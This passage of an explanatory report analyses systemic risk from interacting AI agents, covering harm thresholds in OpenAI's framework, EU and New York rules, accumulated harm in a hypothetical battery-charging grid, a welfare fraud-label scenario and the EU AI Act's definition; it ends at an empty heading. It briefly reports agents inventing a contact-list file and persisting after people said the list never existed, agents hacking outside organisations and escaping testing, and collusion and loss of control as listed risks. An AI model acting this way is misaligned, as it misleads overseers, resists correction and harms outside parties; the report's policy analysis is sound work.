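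OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not require the harm to come from a single incident, but another test has a similar effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company treats a capability as relevant only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. This test excludes slow, reversible harm, however large.

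### When one death is enough

Rules for reporting incidents set a much lower threshold. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced AI models, which the EU classes as posing systemic risk under its own definition. Companies that sign the code promise to report even a single death within 10 days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that their model was involved, directly or indirectly.

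One person's death can therefore be reportable without being systemic. The code's deadlines aren't ordered by harm to victims either. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A breach that injures nobody has a shorter deadline than a death. One plausible reason is that a thief can copy a stolen model within hours, so the harm may spread before a late report arrives.

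The infrastructure rule combines two of the four measures by requiring the disruption to be both serious and irreversible. The hour-long battery outage would not meet the two-day rule. On a strict reading, a week-long blackout of the whole region would not meet it either if the power came back. The company might still have to report the blackout as serious harm to property, but it would have 15 days to do so.

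New York also has a lower tier, the "critical safety incident", which developers must report within 72 hours, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include any loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, so a single injury can be enough. But New York's list of incidents is narrower than the European one, because a death that results from ten agents behaving exactly as their owners intended would be hard to describe as a loss of control.

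### Fifty small cuts

All these thresholds, high or low, apply to single events, so they leave out *accumulated harm*, which is large harm made up of many events that are each too small to count. Suppose the battery region counts an outage only if it affects at least 10 percent of demand, or 100 MW. The 200 MW outage counts. Now suppose the fleets overshoot the reserve by only 20 MW, because five charge at full power and a sixth at half power. If the operator cuts off 2 percent of demand on each of fifty afternoons, none of those outages counts.

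None of the fifty small cuts officially counts as an outage, but if every cut lasts an hour, together they withhold 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh), five times the 200 MWh withheld by the single large one. The official count is zero whether the operator rotates the small cuts, so that every customer in the region loses power for an hour, or always cuts off the same customers, who then lose power for fifty hours each.

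The obvious repair is to count a series of events when its total passes a limit of its own:

$$\max_t h_t\ge T\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{t\in W}h_t\ge A,$$

where $h_t$ is the harm in hour $t$, $T$ is the threshold for a single hour, and $A$ is the limit for the total over a period $W$. The limit $A$ can't simply be 10 percent again. The region uses about 8.8 million MWh in a year, of which the fifty cuts are roughly a hundredth of one percent. A 10 percent threshold for annual supply would exclude even a month-long blackout of the entire region. With $T$ at 100 MWh and $A$ at 500 MWh a year, the formula counts both the single outage and the series.

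Total energy is often a poor measure of harm, because the same amount can do more harm in one long cut than in many short ones. A freezer, for example, keeps its contents cold through fifty separate hours without power but not through fifty hours in a row. The sum also has to leave out unrelated events, so someone must first establish that the small events share a mechanism. If storms caused thirty of the fifty cuts, the fleets are responsible for only 400 MWh and stay below the limit.

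### The welfare scenario

Darius and colleagues intend their subject to include slow harm. In their introduction, they mention gradual erosion alongside sudden catastrophe and give social media's effect on polarisation as an example. They develop a slow case in detail in a scenario set in a future welfare state. Public authorities there use AI agents to check claims, pay benefits and look for fraud, and citizens have agents that apply on their behalf.

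The scenario starts with one application, for which an authority's agent combines data about the applicant into a fraud risk score. The law forbids the agent to use ethnicity or religion, but a postal code can stand in for them, and an honest applicant from a poor district is labelled "high risk". Other authorities, such as the tax office and the employment service, receive the label without the data or the model behind it, and their agents treat it as a fact about the person, like age. These agents were also trained on similar data, so they tend to reach the same judgement, and each takes the others' agreement as confirmation. The label becomes what Darius and colleagues call an "administrative truth".

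A hypothetical example shows how misleading such agreement can be. Suppose that a million honest people and 10,000 cheats apply for benefits, and that the agents of four authorities each flag every cheat but also 5 percent of the honest applicants. If the four agents judge independently, all of them flag only about six honest people, so an applicant with four flags is almost certainly a cheat. If three of the agents just repeat the flag they received, 50,000 honest people end up with four flags, and only one in six people with four flags is a cheat. An official who looks at a file with four flags can't tell whether the agents judged independently.

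Later steps make the error look correct. Authorities send more inspectors to "high-risk" districts. The inspectors find more violations because they look harder, which seems to justify sending even more. Some residents stop applying for benefits to avoid suspicion. The agents treat the drop in applications as a drop in need, and the authorities reduce the budget. Eventually citizens, or the agents that represent them, withdraw from a system they no longer trust.

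If each of the 50,000 honest people loses €300 in delayed or refused payments, the total is €15 million, ten times the cost of the battery outage. But the largest single event may be one refused application. On any day only a small share of the system is impaired, and the administration may even look more efficient. The harm lasts for years, and it is difficult to reverse because most of the authorities hold only the label and the people affected can't find out where it came from.

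It is unclear how likely this scenario is. Darius and colleagues call it prospective and know of no multi-agent systems in use in welfare administration. Their main precedent is SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system that the authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods and whose risk labels could pass to other agencies. They also cite Robodebt, an Australian debt-recovery scheme that a Royal Commission called "crude and cruel". Both cases are good evidence for biased scores and the loss of trust that follows, but weaker evidence for agents confirming one another's mistakes, because neither involved a group of interacting AI agents.

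### Small events that weaken the system

In the examples so far, small harms add up, but they can also make the next event worse. Kasirzadeh builds a theory of existential risk on this possibility. Under the conventional *decisive* hypothesis, an advanced AI system causes an abrupt, huge catastrophe. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a trigger that it could earlier have survived causes it to collapse. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who excluded accumulation by defining a catastrophe as one decisive event and not "any combination of events that is bad in sum".

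In the battery region, small overloads could wear the system down rather than only add up. Suppose each one damages some of the spare generators and permanently reduces the reserve by 2 MW. After fifty overloads, the reserve has fallen from 200 to 100 MW, and three fleets charging at once can exceed it, where it once took six. If the fleets charge independently, each a fifth of the time, the probability of a shortage at a given moment has risen from 0.6 percent to 32 percent, even though the fleets behave as they always did. An investigator with records only of large outages would see three fleets charging, as they had many times without trouble, and could not explain the failure.

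Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and rights violations have weakened society over many years. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents, markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't organise a response. The story shows how these problems interact, but it is a poor test of the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh says a modest disturbance could be enough once systems are fragile, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a catastrophe in almost any society.

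Critics may object that nobody can track how thousands of small disruptions combine, which would make the hypothesis useless for assessing risk. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage because it draws attention to monitoring, early warning signs and critical thresholds. That is a reason to try monitoring, but it doesn't show that it would work, and the paper leaves the threshold values to later research. The objection is strongest for a whole civilisation and weaker for the battery region, where an engineer could measure the reserve every week.

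### High thresholds or low ones

OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size. This reasoning is sound. If every death involving two AI agents counted as systemic, the term would no longer distinguish systemic events from other accidents, and an authority that received ten thousand reports a year might overlook the most serious one.

An authority that records only events that kill more than 50 people may have no records until the first disaster, because such events are rare. Without records, it can't estimate how often they happen or see that a reserve is shrinking.

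Much of the conflict disappears if the threshold for recording an event is lower than the threshold for calling it systemic. New York and the EU already separate the two to some extent. New York's yearly public reports on incidents are due only from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act requires these reports to use anonymous, aggregated figures, which may make it hard to tell whether several incidents had a common cause.

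A low threshold doesn't help unless somebody combines the records. Each battery owner's log would show one fleet charging normally, and only the grid operator would see the overload. The European Commission lets a company put similar serious incidents into one report, but this rule doesn't make many minor events count as a serious one. Each company also reports on its own models, so harm spread across five providers may appear in five separate files. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, similar to how financial regulators watch for systemic risk.

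### Near misses and very improbable events

The European code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Companies that sign it must report patterns in near misses if the patterns are probably connected to a serious incident. Authorities therefore receive the data only after a serious incident, and companies may leave them out of the initial report. This is too late for accumulated harm, so a useful log would record each near miss as it occurs, with the remaining safety margin.

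Near misses are informative only if they arise in the same way as disasters. When ten fleets charge independently, exactly five charge at once 2.6 percent of the time, which uses the whole reserve without causing a failure. This happens about four times as often as a shortage, so the operator gets plenty of warning. When all ten follow one price, either none or all of them charge, so a log of moments when the reserve ran low would stay empty until the first outage.

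The warning would come from a different kind of near miss. On a mild day when the region needs only 700 MW, ten fleets raise demand by 400 MW at once. The new total of 1,100 MW is still 100 MW below supply, so no lights go out. The log should therefore include how many agents acted together, even when the margin was comfortable.

Some events are so improbable that there are no near misses to record. An empty log doesn't make their probability zero. If a system has run for $n$ independent afternoons without an outage, the highest daily probability $p$ that is still compatible with this record, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, follows from

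$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 afternoons without an outage, $p$, the chance of an outage on a given afternoon, could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or about one outage a year. This limit holds only while conditions stay the same. If the owners switch all ten fleets to the same price signal, the record from those 1,000 afternoons is little help in estimating the new risk.

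For such events, a risk register should separate severity from probability, as de Bandt and Hartmann do for banking crises. The severity entry uses all four measures to describe what would happen if the event occurred. The probability entry gives a range and the evidence for it, which may be a simulation or an expert's guess.

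## How is the risk bounded to a domain or subsystem?

In the battery example, ten fleets charged at once and the grid operator cut off a district that uses 200 MW. That is all of the district's demand, a fifth of the region's, and 0.4% of the demand of a country that uses 50,000 MW.

| System | Normal demand | Share cut | How the event looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The district | 200 MW | 100% | Collapse |
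| The region | 1,000 MW | 20% | Partial failure |
| The country | 50,000 MW | 0.4% | Negligible |

The same people lose power for the same hour in all three rows. With a severity threshold of 10 percent, the outage counts for the district and the region but not for the country, so nobody can apply a threshold before drawing the system boundary.

Renn, Lucas and colleagues (2017) argue in *Things are different today* that well-known definitions of systemic risk leave the system's boundary open. Kaufman and Scott's definition, the breakdown of an entire system as opposed to its parts, doesn't limit what counts as a system. A single firm's bankruptcy and the lighting of a match both fit it, because in each case a whole system breaks down and most of its parts fail together. The definition that the Financial Stability Board and two other bodies proposed in 2009 names the financial system but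 doesn't specify where that system ends. People's emotions, politics and responses to incentives all affect finance, and a boundary wide enough to include them would take in much of society.

### One attack on three networks

Darius and colleagues write that a systemic risk always depends on "a particular domain or overlapping domains". They illustrate this by comparing virus attacks on three networks. In the power network, a coordinated attack on power stations, transmission networks and smart meters could cause a blackout almost at once. An attack might also stop the gas network from working, but there would still be gas in the pipes. On the internet, they expect virus scanners, backups and other protections to prevent a complete failure, even if the attack affected every server and router.

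The gas case is the most convincing. A power grid has to match generation to consumption from second to second, while a gas pipeline holds a stock that customers can use for a while after the pumps stop. An hour's interruption can therefore leave electricity customers without light for an hour, while gas customers notice no loss. Knowing only that a virus disabled the controls for an hour isn't enough to tell how much harm it did.

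The internet case is weaker because protective software can itself be the weak point. If every server runs the same virus scanner, one faulty update can reach all of them.

The comparison also treats each network separately. Routers and some gas compressors run on electricity, and gas-fired power stations need gas. A long enough blackout can therefore cause a gas shortage and an internet outage.

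### Harm that leaves its domain

Other researchers regard this kind of spread as typical of systemic risk. The OECD's *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003) deals with risks to "the systems on which society depends", such as health, transport and telecommunications. It contrasts them with car accidents, which harm individuals but have only an isolated effect on society. According to the report, connections between systems make it easier to gather information and organise help, but they also give harm more channels to spread through. A later OECD publication describes impacts that cascade through economic, social and ecological systems and irreversibly breach their boundaries.

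The risk researchers Ortwin Renn and Pia-Johanna Schweizer have argued in several works that systemic risk can spread beyond the system where it starts. *Systemic Risks from Different Perspectives* (2022), which they wrote with others, lists effects on other systems as a characteristic of systemic risk. In *Navigating systemic risk*, Schweizer and Juhola (2025) study feedback both among the components of a system and between that system and others. Their case studies are COVID-19 and climate change, which have both affected more than one domain.

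Causes can cross domains too. Renn and colleagues argue that the financial system became unstable before 2008 partly because growing inequality increased the demand for credit and governments supported lending to avoid social tensions. An analyst who studied only the banks would have missed why so many people wanted loans.

Darius and colleagues are right that the domain determines how a failure happens and what counts as one, but Renn, Schweizer and the OECD are also right that it doesn't determine where the harm stops. These views conflict only if harm must cross into another domain to count as systemic. That condition would oddly exclude a day-long regional blackout in which every hospital, phone mast and water pump had its own generator, because the failure would stay within the electricity domain even though every home lost power. It makes more sense to record and measure any spread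 to other domains than to require it.

The cross-domain view needs boundaries as well. The OECD's 2003 report covers natural disasters, industrial accidents, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety, but excludes systemic risks to financial markets. Renn and colleagues also object that its definition doesn't specify how large the impact must be, how many people make up a society, or how much that society must depend on the system. They see no plausible way to answer these questions. There may be no general answer, but a grid operator can still set thresholds for one region and document them.

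### What would "overlapping domains" require?

Darius and colleagues don't explain when two domains overlap. Two domains overlap when they share a part or when one supplies the other, as when a computer virus shuts down a hospital during an epidemic. In the welfare scenario, the tax office and the employment service overlap because they use the same fraud label. Darius and colleagues point out that a new infectious disease and a new computer virus can spread in similar ways, but domains can have similar structures without affecting each other.

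Electricity and gas show what an analysis of overlapping domains has to include. Suppose that every megawatt of power cut reduces the gas supply by 0.5 MW, because compressors stop, and that every megawatt of gas lost reduces electricity generation by 0.4 MW, because some power stations burn gas. If $x$ is the total power lost, $y$ is the gas lost and the first shortage is 200 MW, then

$$x=200+0.4\,y,\qquad y=0.5\,x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{200}{1-0.4\times 0.5}=250.$$

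The region loses 250 MW of power, a quarter of its demand, and 125 MW of gas. An analyst who looked only at electricity would predict a loss of 200 MW and couldn't explain the other 50 MW, while one who looked only at gas would see compressors stop without finding any fault in the gas network.

An analysis of overlapping domains therefore has to identify the parts that connect them and trace the effects in both directions. It also needs a separate measure of failure for each domain, because a shortage that blacks out a district may leave gas customers unaffected for hours. Adding 250 and 125 would count part of the loss twice, because some of the missing gas would have become electricity.

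### Drawing the line by function

The most obvious boundary encloses everything that serves one function. For power supply, that means the power stations, lines, operator and battery fleets.

Knowing a system's function also helps to identify its subsystems. A subsystem is a part of a system that can be described, and can fail, as a unit. Each of the region's districts is a subsystem for supplying power, because it can lose power while the others keep it. A random selection of one household from each street is not a subsystem, even if it uses as much electricity as a district.

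But whether the cut counts as a failure depends on how one describes the system's function. The operator cut off a district to keep the other four running, which was a success if the function is to keep the grid stable and a failure if it is to supply every home. Supplying every home is the better description for a study of harm to residents, although an engineer may have good reasons to use the other.

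Defining a system by its function also sets no natural boundary. Power stations need gas, the gas company needs a bank, and the bank needs electricity. If the system includes everything its function depends on, it soon includes the whole economy.

### Strong links inside, weak links across

The economist Herbert Simon's idea of near decomposability helps with this problem. A system is nearly decomposable if its subsystems have strong links inside them and weak links between them. *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the example of a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the temperature varies at first, it evens out within each room in hours, but the differences between rooms last for days. Over an afternoon, one can study each room almost as if the others did not exist. Over a week, one must also account for the other rooms, but only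 for their average temperature.

The same reasoning applies to electricity prices. Suppose that traders close half of any price gap between two districts in the same region every hour. A narrow power line connects this region to the next, so they close only 2 percent of a gap between the two regions every hour. If $g_0$ is the initial gap and $c$ is the share that traders close each hour, the gap after $t$ hours is

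$$g_t=g_0(1-c)^t.$$

A boundary based on the strength of links is incomplete until the analyst chooses a period. A €10 gap between districts shrinks to 16 cents in six hours. The same gap between regions is still €8.86 after six hours but falls to 34 cents within a week. The two regions are therefore separate systems in a study of one afternoon but a single system in a study of one month.

The strength of a link also has to be judged against the remaining safety margin. Suppose the neighbour can draw up to 50 MW through the line, which looks weak because it is only 5 percent of the region's demand. When few fleets are charging, the 200 MW reserve can cover this draw, and the link is safe to ignore. But when four fleets are charging, they use 160 MW of the reserve and leave only 40 MW, so the neighbour's 50 MW causes a shortage of 10 MW.

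The speed at which failures spread also matters. Renn and colleagues cite Charles Perrow's hypothesis that tightly coupled complex systems are prone to failure. They also quote Steven Schwarcz, who wrote that tight coupling in credit markets lets events become a crisis with "little time or opportunity to intervene". In their view, globalisation tightened such links in finance. An analyst who measured the links only in a calm year could therefore put the boundary in the wrong place.

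Drawing the system's boundary at weak links can also separate agents that will fail together, such as two battery fleets that run the same software in unconnected regions. A map of links should therefore include shared models and suppliers as possible sources of a common shock.

### Who can govern the agents?

A third way to bound the risk is by who has authority over the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by the minimum governance the interacting agents share.

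- **Singular governance:** one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. An example is a group of coding agents that work on a company's private software.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment and accept common rules, as in an online marketplace. Each can control its own agents but not the others'.
- **Open environments:** agents meet through public infrastructure with no central authority. Any common rules depend on voluntary standards.

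The battery outage could happen in all three settings. If one firm owned all ten fleets, it could tell them to charge at different times. If ten owners had signed the grid operator's connection agreement, the operator could write staggered charging into the rules. If the batteries were in thousands of homes, their owners had made no agreement, and their agents took prices from a public website, nobody could order them to stagger charging. The district would lose the same 200 MW in each case. The setting therefore helps identify who could have prevented the outage, but not how much of the system failed.

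An organisation may also control less of a system than it thinks. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may believe it governs every agent in its customer service system because it expects customers to be people. If a customer sends an AI agent instead, the system includes an agent that the company doesn't control. Hiring a vendor to run an agent doesn't necessarily have the same effect, because Reid and colleagues treat the company and the vendor as jointly deploying that agent.

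A failure can be complete within a setting and still do little harm outside it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of the report it commissioned, describes an experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent made up a contact list and asked another to use it. The second created an empty file with a name that implied it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and been corrupted. The failure was total within the group, because all the agents turned to recovering the list even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

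### How much passes through the boundary?

All three methods draw a boundary, but effects usually cross it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) studies this for "sandbox economies", linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. It defines a sandbox's permeability as the extent to which developments inside it can influence the outside world and vice versa. Influence can be strong in one direction and weak in the other.

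Tomašev and colleagues argue that a fully sealed sandbox would be useless, because the agents trade for people outside it. In one of their examples, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in return for payment in a currency that only agents use, which it can spend on another of its user's requests. The payment stays inside the sandbox, but the trade affects where both users spend their holidays.

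A separate currency can still reduce the spread of a financial crisis by insulating the rest of the economy from fast trading among agents. How well it does so depends on the rules for exchanging that currency for ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues add that no single actor controls how permeable the boundary between the two economies is. If nine exchanges limited how much agent currency a trader could convert, traders could use a tenth that didn't. Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast and probably permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people coordinate to change course.

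A crash in such an economy could spill over into the human one, much as they fear from automated share trading after the "flash crash" of 2010, when American stock prices collapsed within minutes. They don't measure how likely this is. Measuring it is difficult partly because permeability differs between channels, such as money and electricity. Suppose the ten battery fleets trade charging times in a currency that nobody can convert into euros. If the currency lost all its value, no owner's bank account would change. But the district could still lose power, because the fleets would still draw on the same 200 MW reserve.

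### A procedure for drawing the boundary

These methods work best together. We can use function to identify what has to keep working, the strength of links to help decide where to draw the boundary, and governance to determine who can act. A grid operator could combine them as follows.

1. **Name the function to protect.** In the battery region, it is to supply every home with power. "Keep the grid stable" would hide the outage.
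2. **List the agents and everyone they affect.** The list includes the ten fleets, their owners, the grid operator and the residents, who made none of the decisions. In an open environment it may be impossible to complete, because one agent can register under several identities.
3. **Trace the links.** These include the price, the reserve, payments and shared software. A diagram of planned connections would probably miss some. Reid and colleagues found in interviews with companies that few had deliberately connected their agents, but that office agents could meet through shared documents, calendars and code.
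4. **Cut where the links are weak.** The test is whether the most that could pass through a link would use up the remaining safety margin. If the line to the next region can carry only 5 MW and the reserve rarely falls below 40, the boundary can run there.
5. **Record what crosses.** Harm outside the boundary is called spillover. Suppose the district that lost power contains a pumping station, and the outage leaves 30,000 people in the next region without water at a cost of €0.6 million. The weak power line is still a good place for the boundary, but the operator has to list the water failure next to the result.
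6. **Fix the period.** For a single outage, an afternoon is enough. An operator who changes the period to a year has to repeat step 4, because links that were too slow to matter in an afternoon may matter over months.
7. **Recompute with a narrower and a wider boundary.** If the verdict stays the same, the exact line doesn't matter. If it changes, the operator should publish all the results.

Tracing every link in a large system would take too long, but it may not be necessary. Renn and colleagues note that in physical systems close to a breakdown, most details of the parts cancel out and a few variables describe the whole. They expect something similar in society, though researchers there have to find the variables by observation. In the battery region, the remaining reserve is an obvious candidate for such a variable.

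For the battery outage, the last step gives these results, which leave out everyone's gains.

| Boundary | Share of power demand cut | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The ten fleets | None | None |
| The district | 100% | €1.5 million |
| The region | 20% | €1.5 million |
| The region and its neighbour, which uses 1,500 MW | 8% | €2.1 million |
| The country | 0.4% | €2.1 million |

From the district down, the share falls while the loss stays the same or rises. With gains left out, a wider boundary can never reduce the total loss, because it only adds people who may have suffered one. The share can move either way. If a system of size $n$ suffers harm $h$, and a wider boundary adds a part of size $\Delta n$ with harm $\Delta h$, the share rises only when

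$$\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta n}>\frac{h}{n},$$

which means that the event hit the added part harder than the original system. Adding the district to the ten fleets, which were using 400 MW and lost none of it, raises the share from zero to a third. Adding the neighbouring region to the first region lowers it from 20 to 8 percent.

### Too narrow and too wide

A boundary around the ten fleets excludes all the harm, because everyone who lost power is outside it. The owners would record ten successful purchases of cheap electricity. This error is easy to make with AI agents because their developers usually test whether the agents complete their tasks, and the people harmed may have no part in those tasks.

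The taxonomy by Darius and colleagues, which counts only harm outside the multi-agent system as systemic, can produce the opposite error. Since people can be agents too, an analyst may include the district's residents in the system, perhaps because their electricity use affects the reserve. The outage then counts as an internal failure, and therefore as merely technical. The wider boundary ought to make the harm easier to see, but it removes the same harm from the taxonomy. The analyst can avoid this by listing the harm to each group before deciding whether that group is part of the system.

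A boundary can also be so wide that serious regional failures don't count as systemic. If the threshold is a loss of 10 percent of national demand, even a blackout of the whole region wouldn't qualify, because the region uses only 2 percent of the country's electricity.

Renn and colleagues risk this error when they list "global in nature" as a main property of systemic risk. Taken as a strict condition, it would exclude the collapse of a national power grid if other countries carried on as usual. They chose the property partly to keep out small cases like the match, and they accept that some non-global risks, such as industrial accidents, share important features with global ones. But a definition can exclude the match without requiring global reach, because nobody relies on a match the way a million people might rely on a system like the battery region for heat, light and water.

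### Can an operator choose the boundary that suits it?

A battery company would prefer the first row of the table, and a national minister would prefer the last. Renn and colleagues acknowledge that such choices serve interests and that concepts can make some actions look legitimate and others not. In their example from finance, John Taylor and Christian Noyer, then governor of the French central bank, disagreed about what authorities may do when a large bank is in trouble. Taylor found no clear operational definition of systemic risk, and Noyer thought regulation had failed to capture it.

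A rule that always uses the boundary giving the largest share would stop the minister from hiding the outage in the national total, but it would need a list of the subsystems that count. Without one, every small failure would count as a collapse, because a house with a blown fuse loses 100 percent of its power. The operator could also try to influence the list.

A better safeguard is to fix the function, the period and the alternative boundaries before anything goes wrong, so that the operator can't switch the boundary from the region to the country after seeing the damage. The people who depend on the function, or a regulator on their behalf, should have a say in naming it. Residents would be unlikely to choose "grid stability" if the operator could then cut off their homes without recording a failure.

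The boundary should also be the same for benefits and harms. If the battery company advertises that its fleets save the region's customers €50,000 a day, it can't draw the boundary around its own batteries when a district loses power.

Operators can fairly argue for a narrow boundary because they control only their own agents. That is a good reason to limit what an operator has to fix, but not what it has to report. The analyst can draw one boundary around the agents an organisation governs and another around the people whose supply is at stake. In the battery region, each owner governs one fleet, but the harm reaches a whole district and the next region's water. If no owner can prevent that harm alone, the analyst can use the two boundaries to see where the owners need a common rule.

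If only the operator holds the records, outsiders can't trace the links that show where the system ends. Under singular governance, a regulator would have to demand the records from one company. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources suggests that in a federated setting, the common rules can require every participant to share relevant monitoring data. In an open environment, no central body can impose such a rule, so the operator's account of where the system ends may be the only one available.

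## Does the EU's legal definition cover harm from interacting agents?

The EU's AI Act contains a definition of systemic risk that a regulator can enforce in 27 countries. The definition can cover harm from interacting agents if at least one of them runs on a very advanced model that makes the harm worse. If every agent runs on a weaker model, the definition probably doesn't cover the harm, however large.

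### Article 3(65), clause by clause

The definition applies only to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which companies build into many products. The language models behind chatbots and most AI agents are examples. A program trained only to buy electricity isn't a general-purpose model, so ten such programs could black out a district without creating a systemic risk in the Act's sense.

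Article 3(65), reprinted in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Capabilities are high-impact if they "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes three readings of "specific".

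1. The *kind* of risk exists only in the most advanced models. Hardly anything would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
2. The *level* of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models, although weaker ones pose it too.
3. The most advanced models have the capability behind the risk, whether or not weaker ones share it. Even ordinary text generation would qualify.

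Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the second reading prevails. That reading fits the Act's general definition of risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm. The Act also ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough.

Oddly, under this reading, the risk from the battery fleets could stop counting as systemic because more models could cause it. Suppose the fleets' agents run on language models and the price is low a fifth of the time. Agents on advanced models detect every low price and charge, so the probability of a shortage at a given moment is 20 percent. Agents on older models each detect a low price only half the time, independently. At least six of the ten must charge together to cause a shortage, which happens in 38 percent of low-price moments,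 so the probability of a shortage is 7.5 percent. The risk is much higher with the advanced models, so it is specific to them and counts as systemic. But if the older models also detected every low price, the risk would be 20 percent with either kind and would no longer be specific to the advanced models.

The second clause requires a significant impact on the Union market. The impact may come from the models' reach or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition requires harm even when the impact comes from reach, because the Act defines "risk" by harm. The part about reach doesn't state this requirement itself, so on its own it would also cover a model whose only effect was to save every European firm money.

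If "Union market" refers only to commerce, large-scale discrimination would count only through its economic effects. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which the market includes the rights and laws that shape it. Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, a summary of a paper by Theodoros Karathanasis, points to another ambiguity. The definition uses "high-impact" for the source of the risk and "significant impact" for its effect, so the two are easy to confuse.

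Finally, the harm must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", the path from a model to the products that companies build with it. A flaw in one model that runs all ten fleets would spread this way. But if the fleets run on ten different models and overload a shared reserve, the harm spreads through the power grid, not the value chain. None of the clauses requires agents to interact, and this last one fits a shared flaw better than harm from interaction.

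### The computing threshold and the power to enforce it

Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ of them per second would take about 116 days to reach the threshold. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, says around 25 models exceed it, though he wrongly describes the threshold as a number of operations per second.

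Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification. A very capable model with near-perfect safeguards might pose no systemic risk. Providers can also argue that their model's specific characteristics should exempt it.

The threshold measures the computing used to train a model, not how many agents run on it. A model trained with $9\times10^{24}$ operations could run a million agents and stay below the threshold. The threshold also applies to each model separately, so the presumption doesn't cover any of ten models trained with $2\times10^{24}$ operations each, even though their combined total is twice the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria that include its autonomy and number of users.

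The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. The investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

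### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks that stem from those models. The Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary Code describes how to do this and sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while Meta has not signed.

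Appendix 1 of the chapter lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, all taken from Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and the impact can spread at scale across the value chain. It also lists six contributing characteristics, most of which fit the battery outage.

| Contributing characteristic | Meaning | The battery outage |
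|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with model capabilities or emerges at the frontier | Only if better models follow the price more closely |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with the model's reach | Yes, if the fleets share a model: five do no harm, six do |
| High velocity | The harm can outpace countermeasures | Yes, a shortage arises as soon as the fleets charge |
| Compounding or cascading | The risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions | Yes, if it stops water pumps or gas compressors |
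| Difficult or impossible to reverse | The changes persist | No, the power returns after an hour |
| Asymmetric impact | A few actors or events cause disproportionate harm | Yes, one fall in the price is enough |

The essential characteristics fit much less well. A loss of €1.5 million in one region is hardly significant for the Union market, and whether the other two fit depends on which models the fleets use. The contributing characteristics can't make up for this, because the legal definition requires all three essential ones.

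The appendix's possible sources of systemic risk include a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems, its tendency towards "mis-coordination or conflict" with them, and its interactions with them in general. The first two entries closely match the three types of failure that Hammond and colleagues distinguish. The chapter's glossary broadens the entries, because "model" normally means one with systemic risk but "AI model" means any model. The provider of an advanced model therefore also has to consider how that model interacts with weak ones.

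A source of risk is not yet a systemic risk, however. The appendix specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Several agents could together cause any of these, but none of them is defined by interaction between agents. Loss of control comes closest, but it means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down "a model". In the battery outage, every owner could have switched off its fleet at any time.

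For all other systemic risks, the provider lists candidates, analyses their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. The examples it must draw on include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure, so a blackout caused by many agents could easily be listed as a candidate. Whether it is then classed as systemic depends on the provider's analysis, under the Commission's supervision.

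### Ten weak models that fail together

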